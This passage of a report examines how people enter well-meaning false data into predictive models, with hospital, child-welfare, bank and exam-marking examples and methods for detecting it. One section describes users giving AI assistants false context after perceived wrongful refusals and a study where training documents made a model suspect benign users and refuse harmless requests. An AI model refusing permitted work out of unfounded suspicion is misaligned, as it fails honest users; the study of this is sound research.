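| False ticks for 80 people at random | 54 of 280 (19.3%) | 72 of 720 (10%) | 126 |

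The false ticks keep 20 people out of hospital if the staff choose well and 4 if they choose at random. Both cases require 80 extra courses of visits.

But breathlessness now looks at most half as dangerous as it is. The return rate for patients marked breathless falls from 50% to 25% even when every entry is true, and random false ticks lower it further, to 19.3%. If the hospital reserved visits for groups in which at least 20% of patients return, it would keep visiting breathless patients if the records were honest, but the false ticks would lead it to stop. The return rate for breathless patients would then go back up to 50%.

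A careful developer would try to estimate what would have happened without the visits. The hospital knows whom it visited, but every patient with a tick got visits, so the developer has no unvisited patients with a tick to compare them with. The developer would need a trial, or a period when the hospital had too few nurses to visit them all.

The German liver records could have produced both kinds of damage. If a hospital falsely reported dialysis for a patient with healthy kidneys, the patient would be recorded as being on dialysis, get a liver sooner and quite possibly survive. Anyone who re-estimated the score from such records without allowing for the transplants would underestimate the danger of needing dialysis.

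### What the log of accepted recommendations leaves out

With the false ticks, the hospital's log shows 1,000 recommendations and no disagreements. If the staff had filled in the form accurately and openly overruled the model for the same 80 people, the log would show 80 overrides, or 8% of recommendations.

Those overrides would be useful to a developer. If the staff had chosen the people with nobody at home, 20 of the 80 (25%) would have returned even with visits, compared with 5.6% of the patients who were neither breathless nor visited. A developer who knew that visits halve the risk could work out that the chosen patients' risk without visits was about 50%, and would want to know what the staff had noticed. If the staff had chosen at random, only 4 of the 80 (5%) would have returned. Doubling that gives 10%, the same as for everyone else without the symptom, so the developer could conclude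 that the staff's hunches didn't help identify patients at higher risk.

False ticks prevent both discoveries. They can also make a model repeat its mistakes. If a developer trains the next version to imitate the decisions that staff accepted, that version will learn from 280 accepted visits for patients marked breathless and 720 accepted refusals for patients not marked breathless. It will relearn the original rule, with what looks like unanimous staff support. Poland's labour ministry took the rarity of overrides as a sign that its profiling tool worked. It could have made this mistake if it had been training a model instead of maintaining a fixed scoring rule.

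### Who pays

False entries also harm some patients whose own entries were true. A model trained on the randomly falsified records, before accounting for any effect of the visits, gives every patient marked breathless a 38.6% chance of returning. If the hospital can only visit patients whose predicted chance is above 40%, the 200 patients who really are breathless lose their visits because 80 others were falsely marked breathless.

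Exact falsification can make a model's predictions wrong at places where users enter true data. Suppose the hospital shares its new model with another hospital, which has the same mix of patients but whose staff fill in the form truthfully. The model gives the 800 patients without the symptom a 5.6% chance of returning, so it predicts that about 44 of them will, but 80 do. It underestimates the risk only for those with nobody at home, whose actual risk is 50%. Staff at the first hospital protect these patients by ticking the symptom box, but staff at the second don't, and the new model gives these patients a lower risk than the old one did.

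Training on both hospitals' records wouldn't fix this. Of the 1,520 patients without a tick, 120 (7.9%) returned. That rate is too low for the hospital with honest records, where it is 10%, and too high for the other, where it is 5.6%. The same error can occur within one hospital if experienced staff leave and their replacements don't know to enter false ticks.

Organisations that try to protect themselves against gaming can also burden honest people. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that deserving people must bear to be accepted. Suppose a lender would accept anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying if nobody gamed its rule. When people do game it, the lender can make more accurate decisions by raising that threshold. Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,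 any accuracy gained this way increases the social burden. They also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the lender's accuracy improves. They illustrate this with American credit-score data, and note that even creditworthy people open extra credit lines just to improve their scores.

The proof assumes that the better a risk someone wants to appear, the harder it is. That is reasonable for a borrower who has to change their finances, but a false tick takes one click whoever the patient is. The main deterrent is conscience or the risk of getting caught. If the hospital responded by requiring two symptoms instead of one, staff who were willing to lie would tick two boxes, and the burden would fall on breathless patients whose nurses tell the truth.

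### Child welfare scores as training data

Real records are much messier than this, and it is hard to tell which errors are deliberate. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines WARM, a risk assessment from Washington state that more than 30 US states have adopted and that developers have built into newer algorithms. Caseworkers investigating possible abuse or neglect rated the family on WARM and described the case in written notes. Researchers on an earlier project had coded the risks described in the notes for 2,000 cases, so the ratings could be compared with the notes.

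They often disagreed. These are some of the larger gaps:

| Risk described in the notes | Share of those cases marked "no risk" on WARM |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25% |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% |

There were large gaps in the other direction too. In 45% of cases where the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the WARM entry showed a moderate or higher risk based on the child's supposed inability to do so.

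This doesn't show that caseworkers falsified the ratings. The study suggests that WARM's categories may not have fitted the caseworkers' concerns, that they may have written the notes later and remembered the case differently, or that the risk may have changed during the investigation. The two records can also both be right. A caseworker might record on WARM that someone had abused a child, but write in the notes that the child was now safe because a parent had stepped in. Still, someone who trains a model on the ratings alone gets one account of the family and can't tell that the same caseworker also wrote another.

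The researchers then built a model to predict a case's overall risk from the other ratings. It classified 80% of the risky cases and 86.6% of the others correctly. One of the strongest predictors was how well the parents cooperated with the agency, which is largely the caseworker's impression of them. The high accuracy isn't very reassuring, because the caseworker's judgement shaped both the features and the label. If a caseworker exaggerated several ratings to get help for a family and then raised the overall rating to match, the model would look more accurate, since the false ratings would be consistent with each other.

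Predicting an outcome that other people help to decide is a harder test. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained 14 models to predict whether foster children would go back to their parents, using two standard assessments and the topics of caseworkers' notes. The data came from a child welfare agency in the Midwest, which may be the one in Wisconsin where staff changed foster children's needs scores. The model with the highest overall accuracy was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified only 16.7% of the children who did not go back. Random guesses that matched how often each outcome occurred would have identified 20%. A model that used only the notes identified 35.7%.

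The 16.7% may rest on very few children, because only 145 families had the scores this model used and most children went back. False entries are only one possible explanation for the figure. Moon and colleagues cite research in which caseworkers gamed such models, or guessed how they worked, to serve their clients better. Here, though, parents supplied the scores by rating their own attitudes to raising children, and parents who want their children back have an obvious reason to give answers that make them look good. It is also possible that even honest scores had little to do with the outcome.

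Moon and colleagues also point out the problem with labels. An earlier study tested a child welfare model by checking whether children with high scores were later hospitalized more often. But an agency would probably step in when a family scored high, and its help could have prevented some of the injuries the study was meant to count.

### Users who only want a yes

Computer scientists mostly study gaming as *strategic classification*, a theory in which people change their own data to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change their data from x to x′, at a cost of c(x, x′), to get the largest possible value of

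f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Someone who would be rejected therefore gains 2 by changing the data successfully, and will do it if the cheapest change that works costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The Jury, here the school, must choose a rule that will still be accurate after everyone has reacted to it, for instance by requiring more books than it otherwise would. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to do this for some simple kinds of cost, but proved that in general it is computationally hard even to get close to the best rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about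 which problems computers can solve quickly, it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than similar ones.

The theory fits the loan officers at the large European bank quite well, since they wanted customers to pass, but it fits the hospital less well. The Contestant wants to be accepted whether or not they deserve it, whereas the staff want visits for the patients who need them. The Jury also starts with honest examples, because nobody has a reason to change their data until there is a rule to game. A hospital that retrains on its own records doesn't start with honest examples.

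More recent work keeps much of this framework. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) considers people who imitate their peers, much as new caseworkers in Wisconsin learned from colleagues which ratings to raise. It still assumes that each person weighs a favourable decision against the cost of manipulation. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) examines whether the theory still describes applicants who get advice from an AI assistant on improving their profiles for a loan, a job or a college place.

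### Users who want the right answer

In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) object that the usual theory treats everyone as if they were trying to cheat. They study users who, like the system's designers, want correct predictions. In the version closest to well-meaning falsification, each user has a private opinion about the right answer, and that opinion is wrong with probability ε. The user changes the data so that the model's answer matches this opinion, unless doing so would be too burdensome.

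The paper calls incentives *aligned* if some model does at least as well on the changed data as the best possible model does on the true data. In its simulations, incentives were aligned for a wide range of ε, which means users' changes often helped.

The rarer the model's mistakes are, the better users' judgement has to be to improve on it. In the hospital example, the form on its own misses 80 people who need visits. Suppose staff judge each of the 800 patients without the symptom, get 5% of them wrong, and tick the box for everyone they think needs a visit. They will miss 4 of the 80 and wrongly tick 36 of the other 720, making 40 mistakes instead of 80. If they get 10% wrong, they will miss 8 and wrongly tick 72, which is no better than using the form alone, even though the form leaves out something important.

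Levanon and Rosenfeld's result is the best theoretical support for well-meaning changes, but it requires developers to know, during training, the true features, the correct answers and what each user privately believed. They can then build a model that accounts for the changes and makes good use of them. False inputs usually leave developers without this information. The hospital's developers have only the altered form, so they can't tell a true tick from a false one, and nobody has told them what the staff believed.

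Levanon and Rosenfeld also found that when ε is very low, users' own opinions are more accurate than the model's predictions. In that case, asking the staff which people need a visit would be simpler than using the model.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also found that when changing data takes effort, users change it no more than they have to. Their cases therefore end up exactly at the cut-off, like the 2.5 cm tumour that a surgeon recorded as 3 cm. Standard training methods are designed to leave a gap between the cases on either side of the boundary, which is impossible when users keep moving cases onto it. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead measure the gap from each case's original position, which requires the unaltered data. In a test with real data about shoppers and coats but simulated behaviour, this improved accuracy by up to 6.4%.

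### How far to rely on data that people change

The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how heavily a decision should depend on data that people can manipulate. In their model, the data that someone provides are

x = η + mβγ

Here η (eta) is what the person would report if nothing depended on the answer, which is what the decision maker wants to know. β (beta) is how strongly the decision depends on x, γ (gamma) is how readily this person games the data, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. People change the data more when the decision depends more on the data.

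If everyone were equally inclined to game their reports (the same γ), gaming would do no harm, because the decision maker could subtract the same amount from every report. But people differ, so a high report (x) could reflect a value that would be high without gaming (η) or a strong inclination to game. The more weight the decision puts on reports (β), the harder it is to tell which. Wisconsin's foster care scores have a similar problem, since staff raise some and lower others.

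Frankel and Kartik give an example in which η and γ vary equally and independently, and m is 1. A decision maker who has only seen honest data would choose β = 1. People would then start gaming, and reanalyzing the data would give 0.5. That would reduce the gaming, so the next analysis would give 0.8, then about 0.61, then 0.73. If the decision maker keeps retraining, β settles at about 0.68.

That isn't the best choice, however. The average squared error is lowest at β = 0.59:

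| Policy | β | Error, as a share of the error from ignoring the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 100% |
| Trust the data as if nobody gamed | 1 | 100% |
| Retrain until β stops changing | 0.68 | 32% |
| Best policy | 0.59 | 29% |

At 0.68, a slight reduction in β hardly affects how well the decision maker uses the data, because 0.68 is the best response to that data. But it noticeably reduces gaming, which improves the data. The lower value is hard to maintain, because once β is 0.59, people game less, and a new analysis will show that 0.74 is the best response. Frankel and Kartik therefore say that the decision maker must commit to using the data less than seems justified. A bank with many competitors may not be able to do that, since a rival could use the same data more fully.

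All this assumes that the decision maker doesn't care about γ, the willingness to game, which is reasonable if γ reflects a loan officer's need for a bonus. But a nurse may be readier to tick a false box because the patient has nobody at home, and then γ contains information about who needs help. Frankel and Kartik consider a decision maker who cares about both γ and η, and find that the advice reverses if γ matters enough, which in the example above means more than about 38% of the weight. The decision maker should then rely on the data more heavily than retraining suggests, because a stronger incentive to game makes the gaming more informative about γ.

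The right response to false entries depends on why people make them, which the altered records don't show. The hospital should give the tick more weight if its staff are choosing the right patients, and less if they are choosing at random.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose predictions affect the outcomes or data they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers release a model, people act on its predictions, their actions change the data, and the developers train the next version on those data. The pattern of data that appears after a model's release is written D(θ), where θ (theta) stands for the model's settings. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D does not depend on θ. In medicine, models are often meant to change D, because doctors want to know who is likely to fall ill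 so that they can prevent it.

Strategic classification is one case of this, in which the features change because people game the rule. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) deals with the other main case, in which the prediction directly affects the outcome. The hospital's labels are affected in this way when a visit keeps a breathless patient from returning.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that such predictions can make themselves false or true. Both could happen at the hospital. If it visits patients because their predicted risk is 50%, only 25% return and the prediction looks far too high. If it then retrains and stops visiting groups whose recorded rate is below 30%, the return rate rises to 50% and the new prediction looks far too low. The next version will recommend visits again, and a hospital that only retrains on the latest results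 could alternate like this indefinitely, even if nobody ever enters false data.

Better methods can avoid that, but accuracy isn't enough. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the hospital would be right if it predicted that 25% of breathless patients would return and visited them all, but it would be equally right if it predicted 50% and visited none.

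This framework covers more of the damage than the others because it allows both features and labels to change. It is also less specific. It assumes nothing about people's motives or whether they know the rule, but someone has to work out how the data will respond to each possible model. For the hospital, a developer would need to know how many staff falsify the form, for which patients, and whether they would stop if the model improved. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that individuals can use their data to influence outcomes through the model. Staff who tick the box for patients with nobody at home are doing that on a small scale, though they probably mean to affect only the patient in front of them.

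### False context given to AI assistants

Someone who thinks a general-purpose AI assistant has wrongly refused a harmless request may also give it false information about who they are or why they are asking. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) points out that assistants often have to act on claims they can't check. Dishonest people can misuse an assistant that believes everything, but rejecting every claim it can't check may fail people with legitimate requests.

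Giving an assistant false reasons causes a problem similar to the hospital's random ticks. The more people do it, the weaker any stated reason becomes as evidence, and the assistant may reject true reasons from honest users. Developers who train a new model on these conversations may also mistake a successful deception for a case in which the assistant was right to help.

An experiment from October 2026 shows how suspicion of users in general can affect honest ones. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a language model on invented articles, reports and forum posts about how people use AI. Each copy's documents described the same tasks but gave users different motives. The copy trained on documents about users who mostly exploit others inferred bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. It was also less willing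 than the original model to help with harmless requests and more willing to help with malicious ones, so its suspicion didn't make it safer. In a separate test, the model's beliefs about users shifted noticeably when such documents made up only 1% of the training text.

The results from Kumar and colleagues make it plausible that accounts of users' dishonesty, if enough of them end up in training data, could make later models distrust people who are telling the truth. But the study used descriptions of malicious users, not real conversations in which well-meaning people had lied, so it doesn't show that false context has made any existing assistant more suspicious.

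## What overseers see and how false entries can be found

Managers and regulators usually judge whether a model is working by how accurate it is, how often staff follow or override its advice, and whether anyone complains. False entries can make all of these measures look good even when the people using the model think it is wrong.

Accuracy is the least predictable of the four. In the invented hospital example, false ticks for the right patients made the form look better at predicting who would return. If users pick the wrong cases, accuracy eventually falls, as it did at the large European bank. But an overseer who sees more defaults than expected may well blame the formula or the economy before suspecting the data.

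Records of overrides and agreement are more reliably misleading, because they count a false entry as agreement with the model. Complaints also become less common. A patient whose insurer pays for a scan because of a false entry has nothing to complain about, and the patients who lost their place on the German liver list didn't know it. Staff who have found a way around a bad rule have less reason to keep objecting to it.

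For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed three Chinese-born students undercover as assembly workers in China, at what was then the world's second largest mobile phone factory. Managers there could see almost everything. The students' colleagues taught them faster ways to do their tasks and told them to stop whenever a manager came into view. A whiteboard compared each line's hourly output with its target, and one student noticed that it always showed 100%. Another saw that the person filling in the board wrote 240 every hour without looking at the computer. The line did meet its target by the end of the day, so the invented figures mainly hid the hours when something had gone wrong. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and one worker said everyone was happy because "management sees what they want to see".

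### Quick fixes that nobody reports

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours, and later interviewed 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. Of the 194 failures they saw, 28 were errors and 166 were "problems", meaning that something the nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something else interfered with the nurse's work.

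For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what it took to carry on caring for the patient. Tucker and Edmondson counted a response as dealing with the cause even if the nurse just mentioned the problem to a manager or the department responsible, but only 7% of responses qualified.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, including a few extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever supplied it never learned of the shortage. She saw this as part of her job and was pleased to be able to do it.

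These nurses weren't lazy. Nine out of ten of those whom the researchers watched for a full shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually consider strengths:

- Nurses take personal responsibility for solving problems, so they rarely involve anyone else.
- Units run efficiently, which leaves nurses no spare time to look into causes.
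- Nurses work independently, so there is often no manager nearby who could sort things out with another department.

Asking for help could also make a nurse look incompetent, and 70% of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. Coping took an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift, which left even less time to report anything. Some nurses had given up making suggestions because nobody acted on them.

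The nurses were mostly hunting for supplies and information, so these figures don't show how often people falsify data. But a false entry is the same kind of quick fix, since it solves the problem for one patient and leaves the cause in place. It is also harder to learn from than an empty linen cupboard, which somebody may eventually notice, because the record shows no problem. Tucker and Edmondson warn that when managers hear of no failures, staff probably don't find them available or receptive enough.

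### Comparing entries with an independent source

The most direct way to find a false entry is to compare it with a record the user didn't write, as researchers did with the laboratory's blood-test results in Boston. This works only if such a record exists, so it can't be used for matters of opinion.

An overseer can sometimes create a second record by measuring again. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe how Chicago's public schools did this to find teachers or administrators who had changed pupils' test answers or told them what to write. (Earlier research had found that this cheating increased with the pressure on schools, so much of it was probably self-interested.) A few weeks after the normal tests, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. A typical pupil's score rises by about 15 points a year.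 This is how average reading scores changed between the original test and the retest:

| Why the class was retested | Change in reading score |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain since last year | Down 16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | Down 8.8 |
| Anonymous tip | Down 6.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | Up slightly |
| Chosen at random | Down 2.3 (reading and maths combined) |

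Without the last two groups, a teacher could have blamed the whole drop on pupils trying less hard, since the retest didn't count towards anything. But the other classes more or less kept their scores, so lack of effort can't explain a fall equal to a year's learning.

Retesting is expensive. Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year, but the budget covered only 76 suspected classes, plus the comparison groups. Retesting also works only for things that don't change much in a few weeks. A child's reading ability is fairly stable, but a patient's pain or a foster child's behaviour may really have been worse on the day of the first assessment.

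### Too many scores just past the cut-off

An overseer who can't check individual entries may still see that too many of them fall on the favourable side of a cutoff. The fullest example is New York's Regents exams, which high school pupils need to pass to graduate. The model here is a fixed rule that turns a mark out of 100 into a pass or a fail. The main pass mark was 65, although 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Until 2012, teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own school.

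Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million exams in core subjects that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. If nobody had interfered, about as many pupils should have got 64 as 65. According to Andrews (2016), pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Pupils couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that converted points into final marks.

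To estimate how many marks teachers had raised, Dee and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the numbers of pupils at each mark, ignoring marks close to the cut-offs. They then compared the curve with the actual numbers near the cut-offs. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 1,000 pupils at every mark from 60 to 65, but only 600 pupils got each mark from 60 to 64, and 3,000 got 65. That is 2,000 fewer pupils than predicted just below the pass mark and 2,000 more at it, so teachers seem to have passed 40% of the 5,000 who would have just failed. In the real data, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 44% of the marks close enough to a cut-off to be raised to it, or nearly 6% of all exams.

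The marks do not fit the explanation that teachers were only correcting mistakes. Schools had to mark maths and science exams a second time if the first result was between 60 and 64, but honest corrections would have lowered some marks and raised others well past 65. In those subjects, almost all the extra pupils had exactly 55 or 65. The city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, showed no such jump.

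Most of the inflation probably came from teachers giving an extra point for an essay or another open answer. For any one pupil, that could be a generous but honest judgement. The pattern becomes unmistakable only across thousands of pupils, so this method is much better at showing that a practice exists than at proving that a particular person lied. However, a smaller jump also appeared in an entirely multiple-choice chemistry exam, where a teacher would have had to change or fill in the pupil's answers.

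State officials could have found all this themselves. It became a scandal only in February 2011, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of state data its reporters had obtained through a freedom of information request. An education official then acknowledged that the department had known about the odd pattern for some time.

### What the cut-off method misses

Scores can pile up at a number simply because people like round numbers. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, deals with this by using a threshold that moves. The contract value at which officials must hold an open tender changes every January and depends on the public body's budget, so a spike that moves with the threshold, rather than staying at a round number, is probably due to the rule. Rescoring at the large European bank also moved when the cut-off changed. Checking for pile-ups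 can also be reassuring. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) found no sign of manipulation around a cut-off for HIV treatment based on a count of immune cells, which a doctor can't adjust as easily as an essay mark.

The method needs many cases and a known cut-off that people are trying to reach. It would suit the insurers' 3 cm rule for tumours, or the 60 points that put unemployed people in Poland's third profile. It wouldn't find inflated payments for foster children in Wisconsin, where every extra point is worth money and there is no single cut-off. False entries may also cancel out. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) points out that if some teachers push pupils just above a cut-off and others push pupils just below it, scores will bunch on both sides. An overseer who only looks for a jump between the two sides could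 miss both kinds of false entry.

### Why the teachers did it

Dee and colleagues looked for selfish reasons for raising the marks and didn't find much evidence of them:

- The practice was older than the systems that judged schools by their exam results. Teachers inflated 60% of near-miss marks in 2001 and 2002, and 42% after both systems were in place.
- Schools with poor official grades did it about as much as schools with good ones (43% and 42%).
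- In an experiment that offered schools bonuses partly for exam results, teachers inflated 41% of near-miss marks, compared with 44% at schools without the bonus.

How much a school inflated marks depended partly on which teachers were marking. The inflation persisted in a subject if the same teachers stayed, but hardly at all if they had all left. Dee and colleagues conclude that the teachers most likely wanted to spare pupils the consequences of just failing. This is reasonable, but they reached it mainly by ruling out other motives. They had no data on who marked each exam, and nobody asked the teachers.

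The teachers also helped pupils unevenly. At some schools they gave passing marks to about a quarter of the pupils who had narrowly failed, and at others to more than half. Within the same school, pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour were less likely to get the extra marks. Lipsky worried about this favouritism, although a teacher might say they were using what they knew about who deserved another chance.

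### What happened to the pupils

New York stopped the practice in stages from 2011, so Dee and colleagues could compare pupils who got marks near 65 before and after the change. They used pupils with higher marks to account for other trends. They estimate that an inflated mark raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. The second estimate is less certain because its margin of error just includes zero.

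Their results suggest roughly what would have happened to 100 such pupils if teachers had failed them honestly:

| Without the inflated mark | Pupils | Effect of inflating it |
|---|---|---|
| Retake the exam, pass and graduate with a normal diploma | 50 | Saves them a retake |
| Don't graduate, and wouldn't have anyway | 23 | Little |
| Don't graduate, but would have with the inflated mark | 17 | Helps them |
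| Retake the exam, pass and go on to advanced courses | 10 | Holds them back |

The pupils in the last row seem to have benefited from having to study the basics again, mostly in maths. A teacher would struggle to tell these pupils from the ones who would drop out, and Dee and colleagues couldn't clearly identify which types of pupil gained or lost. The teacher also sees a pupil's relief straight away, but may never learn that the same pupil later avoided advanced maths.

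These estimates leave out wider effects, such as whether employers trust the diploma less. The other studies that Dee and colleagues cite also have mixed results. In Romania, cameras in exam rooms reduced cheating but also reduced the number of poor students who went to college. In an American study, pupils from schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out.

### Changed answers and unusual users

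An overseer can also look for entries that someone kept changing until the model gave the result they wanted, as in the European bank's archive. But this misses experienced users who know what to type the first time. It may also miss new caseworkers if they learn from colleagues which ratings to raise.

Overseers can also compare people who handle similar cases. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) mentions research that used the speeds on traffic tickets to separate lenient police officers from strict ones. An officer who keeps recording speeds just below the point where the fine goes up is probably doing drivers a favour. For a fair comparison, the officers must patrol similar roads. Doctors must likewise have similar patients, because a specialist who reports unusually severe symptoms may have unusually ill patients.

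To deal with this, Jacob and Levitt predicted how each pupil would answer each question, mostly from past scores, and then looked for classes whose answers differed from the predictions in odd ways. In some classes, many pupils gave the same answers to several questions in a row. The best warning sign was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Hospital records may contain similar oddities, such as the Chinese nurse's entries showing that patients in eight rooms all turned over at the same time.

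Comparing people with their peers is a poor way to find false entries if nearly everyone makes them. In New York, there was no sizeable group of schools without inflated marks, so a school with average inflation would have looked normal.

### Asking the people who know

Staff often know about false entries long before an auditor does. Anonymous tips led Chicago to retest four classes that the statistical method would have missed, and reading scores in those classes fell by more than in the randomly chosen classes. Four classes are too few to show how reliable tips are, but the result suggests that tips can reveal false entries that the statistical method misses.

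Asking people is also the only one of these methods that can reveal why they entered false data. In the factory Bernstein studied, workers freely explained their shortcuts to undercover students they took for colleagues. They said managers didn't understand the work, and nobody would accept an improvement from a worker who had no data to support it. Most organisations couldn't justify sending in undercover students, but they could use an outside interviewer who doesn't pass on names.

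People admit to less when they feel unsafe. According to Psych Safety, Edmondson published a study in 1996 in which trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight hospital units over six months. Tucker and Edmondson cite it as evidence that people report more errors when they feel able to take the risk. An overseer who counts what people admit to could therefore get the lowest number from the unit where people are most afraid.

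### Whether punishment drives it out of sight

If managers use these methods to punish people, staff may just become better at hiding what they do. Loan officers who learn that the bank keeps every attempt can work out the figures on paper first. Teachers who learn how Chicago's method works can change the answers to different questions for each pupil, which Jacob and Levitt recognise as a cleverer way to cheat.

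There is reasonable evidence that fear makes people report less. AHRQ PSNet summarises a review that lists blame among the barriers to reporting healthcare errors, and a non-punitive culture among the things that encourage it. *The Barriers and Enhancers to Trust in a Just Culture in Hospital Settings* (2022) says that healthcare workers who want to report errors often meet fear or blame. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) asks what message nurses will take from the case of a colleague named Vaught. She lost her job and licence and was convicted of a crime for an error that the article attributes partly to hospital-wide problems.

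But this evidence is mostly about mistakes. Many hospitals have tried to encourage reporting through a *just culture*, which, as McKay, Innes and Hope (2025) explain in *Just culture in healthcare settings*, treats human error differently from risky or reckless behaviour. Someone who deliberately entered false data hasn't made that kind of error, so a promise not to punish mistakes may not persuade them to speak up. They would need a promise that covers false entries made for a patient's sake, which an employer might be reluctant to give.

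The best experiment on this tested the effect of being watched, not of being punished. Bernstein curtained off two of the factory's assembly lines for five months. Their output of defect-free devices rose from an average of 216 an hour to 240, while the other lines stayed at about 218. Workers said they could now fix problems and try out ideas without putting on a show for managers. Discipline at the factory was fairly mild, and the students saw nothing worse than a few warnings, so people can hide what they do even without the threat of harsh punishment.

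The factory's managers had a good check on results even when they couldn't see the work, because the factory tested its devices and its engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers. A hospital with false records may have no such check, so concluding that hospitals should stop looking at what staff enter would be risky.

Leniency doesn't expose false entries either. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which Chicago had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating, yet they estimated that it happened in 3% to 5% of elementary classes every year. After the retest, the city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon. The retest came before these punishments, so its results can't show whether other teachers then stopped cheating or became more careful.

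New York got rid of inflated marks mainly by taking away the opportunity. In 2011 the state banned schools from marking exams again after a near miss. It then decided that teachers could no longer mark their own pupils' exams, and some of the city's schools tried central marking a year before the others. The table shows the share of near-miss marks that teachers inflated in June of each year:

| Year | Schools that tried central marking early | Other schools |
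|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the changes | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no second marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking at the early schools only | 0.4% (could be chance) | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

Nobody had to identify the teachers responsible, and a marker at another school has no particular pupil to rescue. But some of the practice may have moved to course grades, which teachers still decide and pupils often need to graduate. Dee and colleagues think teachers probably inflate those too. The change also did nothing for the pupils teachers had been trying to help. Dee and colleagues estimate that the inflated marks had allowed about 1,000 more pupils to graduate from the city's schools each year.

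## Whether official ways to overrule a model reduce false entries

An organisation could let people object openly when they think a model is wrong, instead of taking away the opportunity to enter false data as New York did with its exam marks. The hypothesis is that users will enter less false data if open disagreement is allowed, quick, safe and likely to work.

A simple comparison shows how these conditions fit together. Suppose a doctor thinks a treatment would do a patient B units of good. An honest appeal to the insurer works with probability p and takes effort e. A lie works with probability q and costs the doctor d, which covers both a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. Lying is then more attractive than appealing if

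(q − p) × B > d − e

If a lie works 90% of the time and an appeal 60%, and d is 20 and e is 5, the doctor will prefer to lie only if B is above 50. If appeals become more tedious and e rises to 12, that threshold drops to about 27. If e stays at 5 but appeals work 80% of the time, it rises to 150. So a slow or hopeless appeals process should tempt doctors to lie most strongly when the patient is seriously ill.

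The formula assumes that people weigh both options. The caseworkers in Wisconsin often didn't, because they were unlikely to think of requesting an exceptional payment until the day before an assessment was due.

### Doctors' answers when appeals get harder

The most direct test is a survey experiment by Werner and colleagues, who wrote to a random sample of 1,617 American doctors. The doctors read about a patient whose insurer had restricted care the patient needed. They could accept the restriction, appeal it or misrepresent the facts to get around it. The researchers varied how long an appeal would take, how likely it was to succeed and how ill the patient was.

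They later put the same cases to prospective jurors, as UChicago Medicine reported:

| Response | Doctors | Prospective jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 77% | 70% |
| Accept the restriction | 12% | 4% |
| Misrepresent the facts | 11% | 26% |

The researchers varied three factors and, as the hypothesis predicts, doctors were more willing to misrepresent the facts when appeals took longer, when appeals were less likely to succeed and when the patient was sicker. Severity had by far the strongest effect. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the answers differed from what chance would produce, was 71.1 for severity, 8.5 for the length of the appeal and 7.6 for its chance of success. The difficulty of appealing made a particular difference to doctors who had read about a patient with severe angina (chest pain from heart disease), as the formula would suggest.

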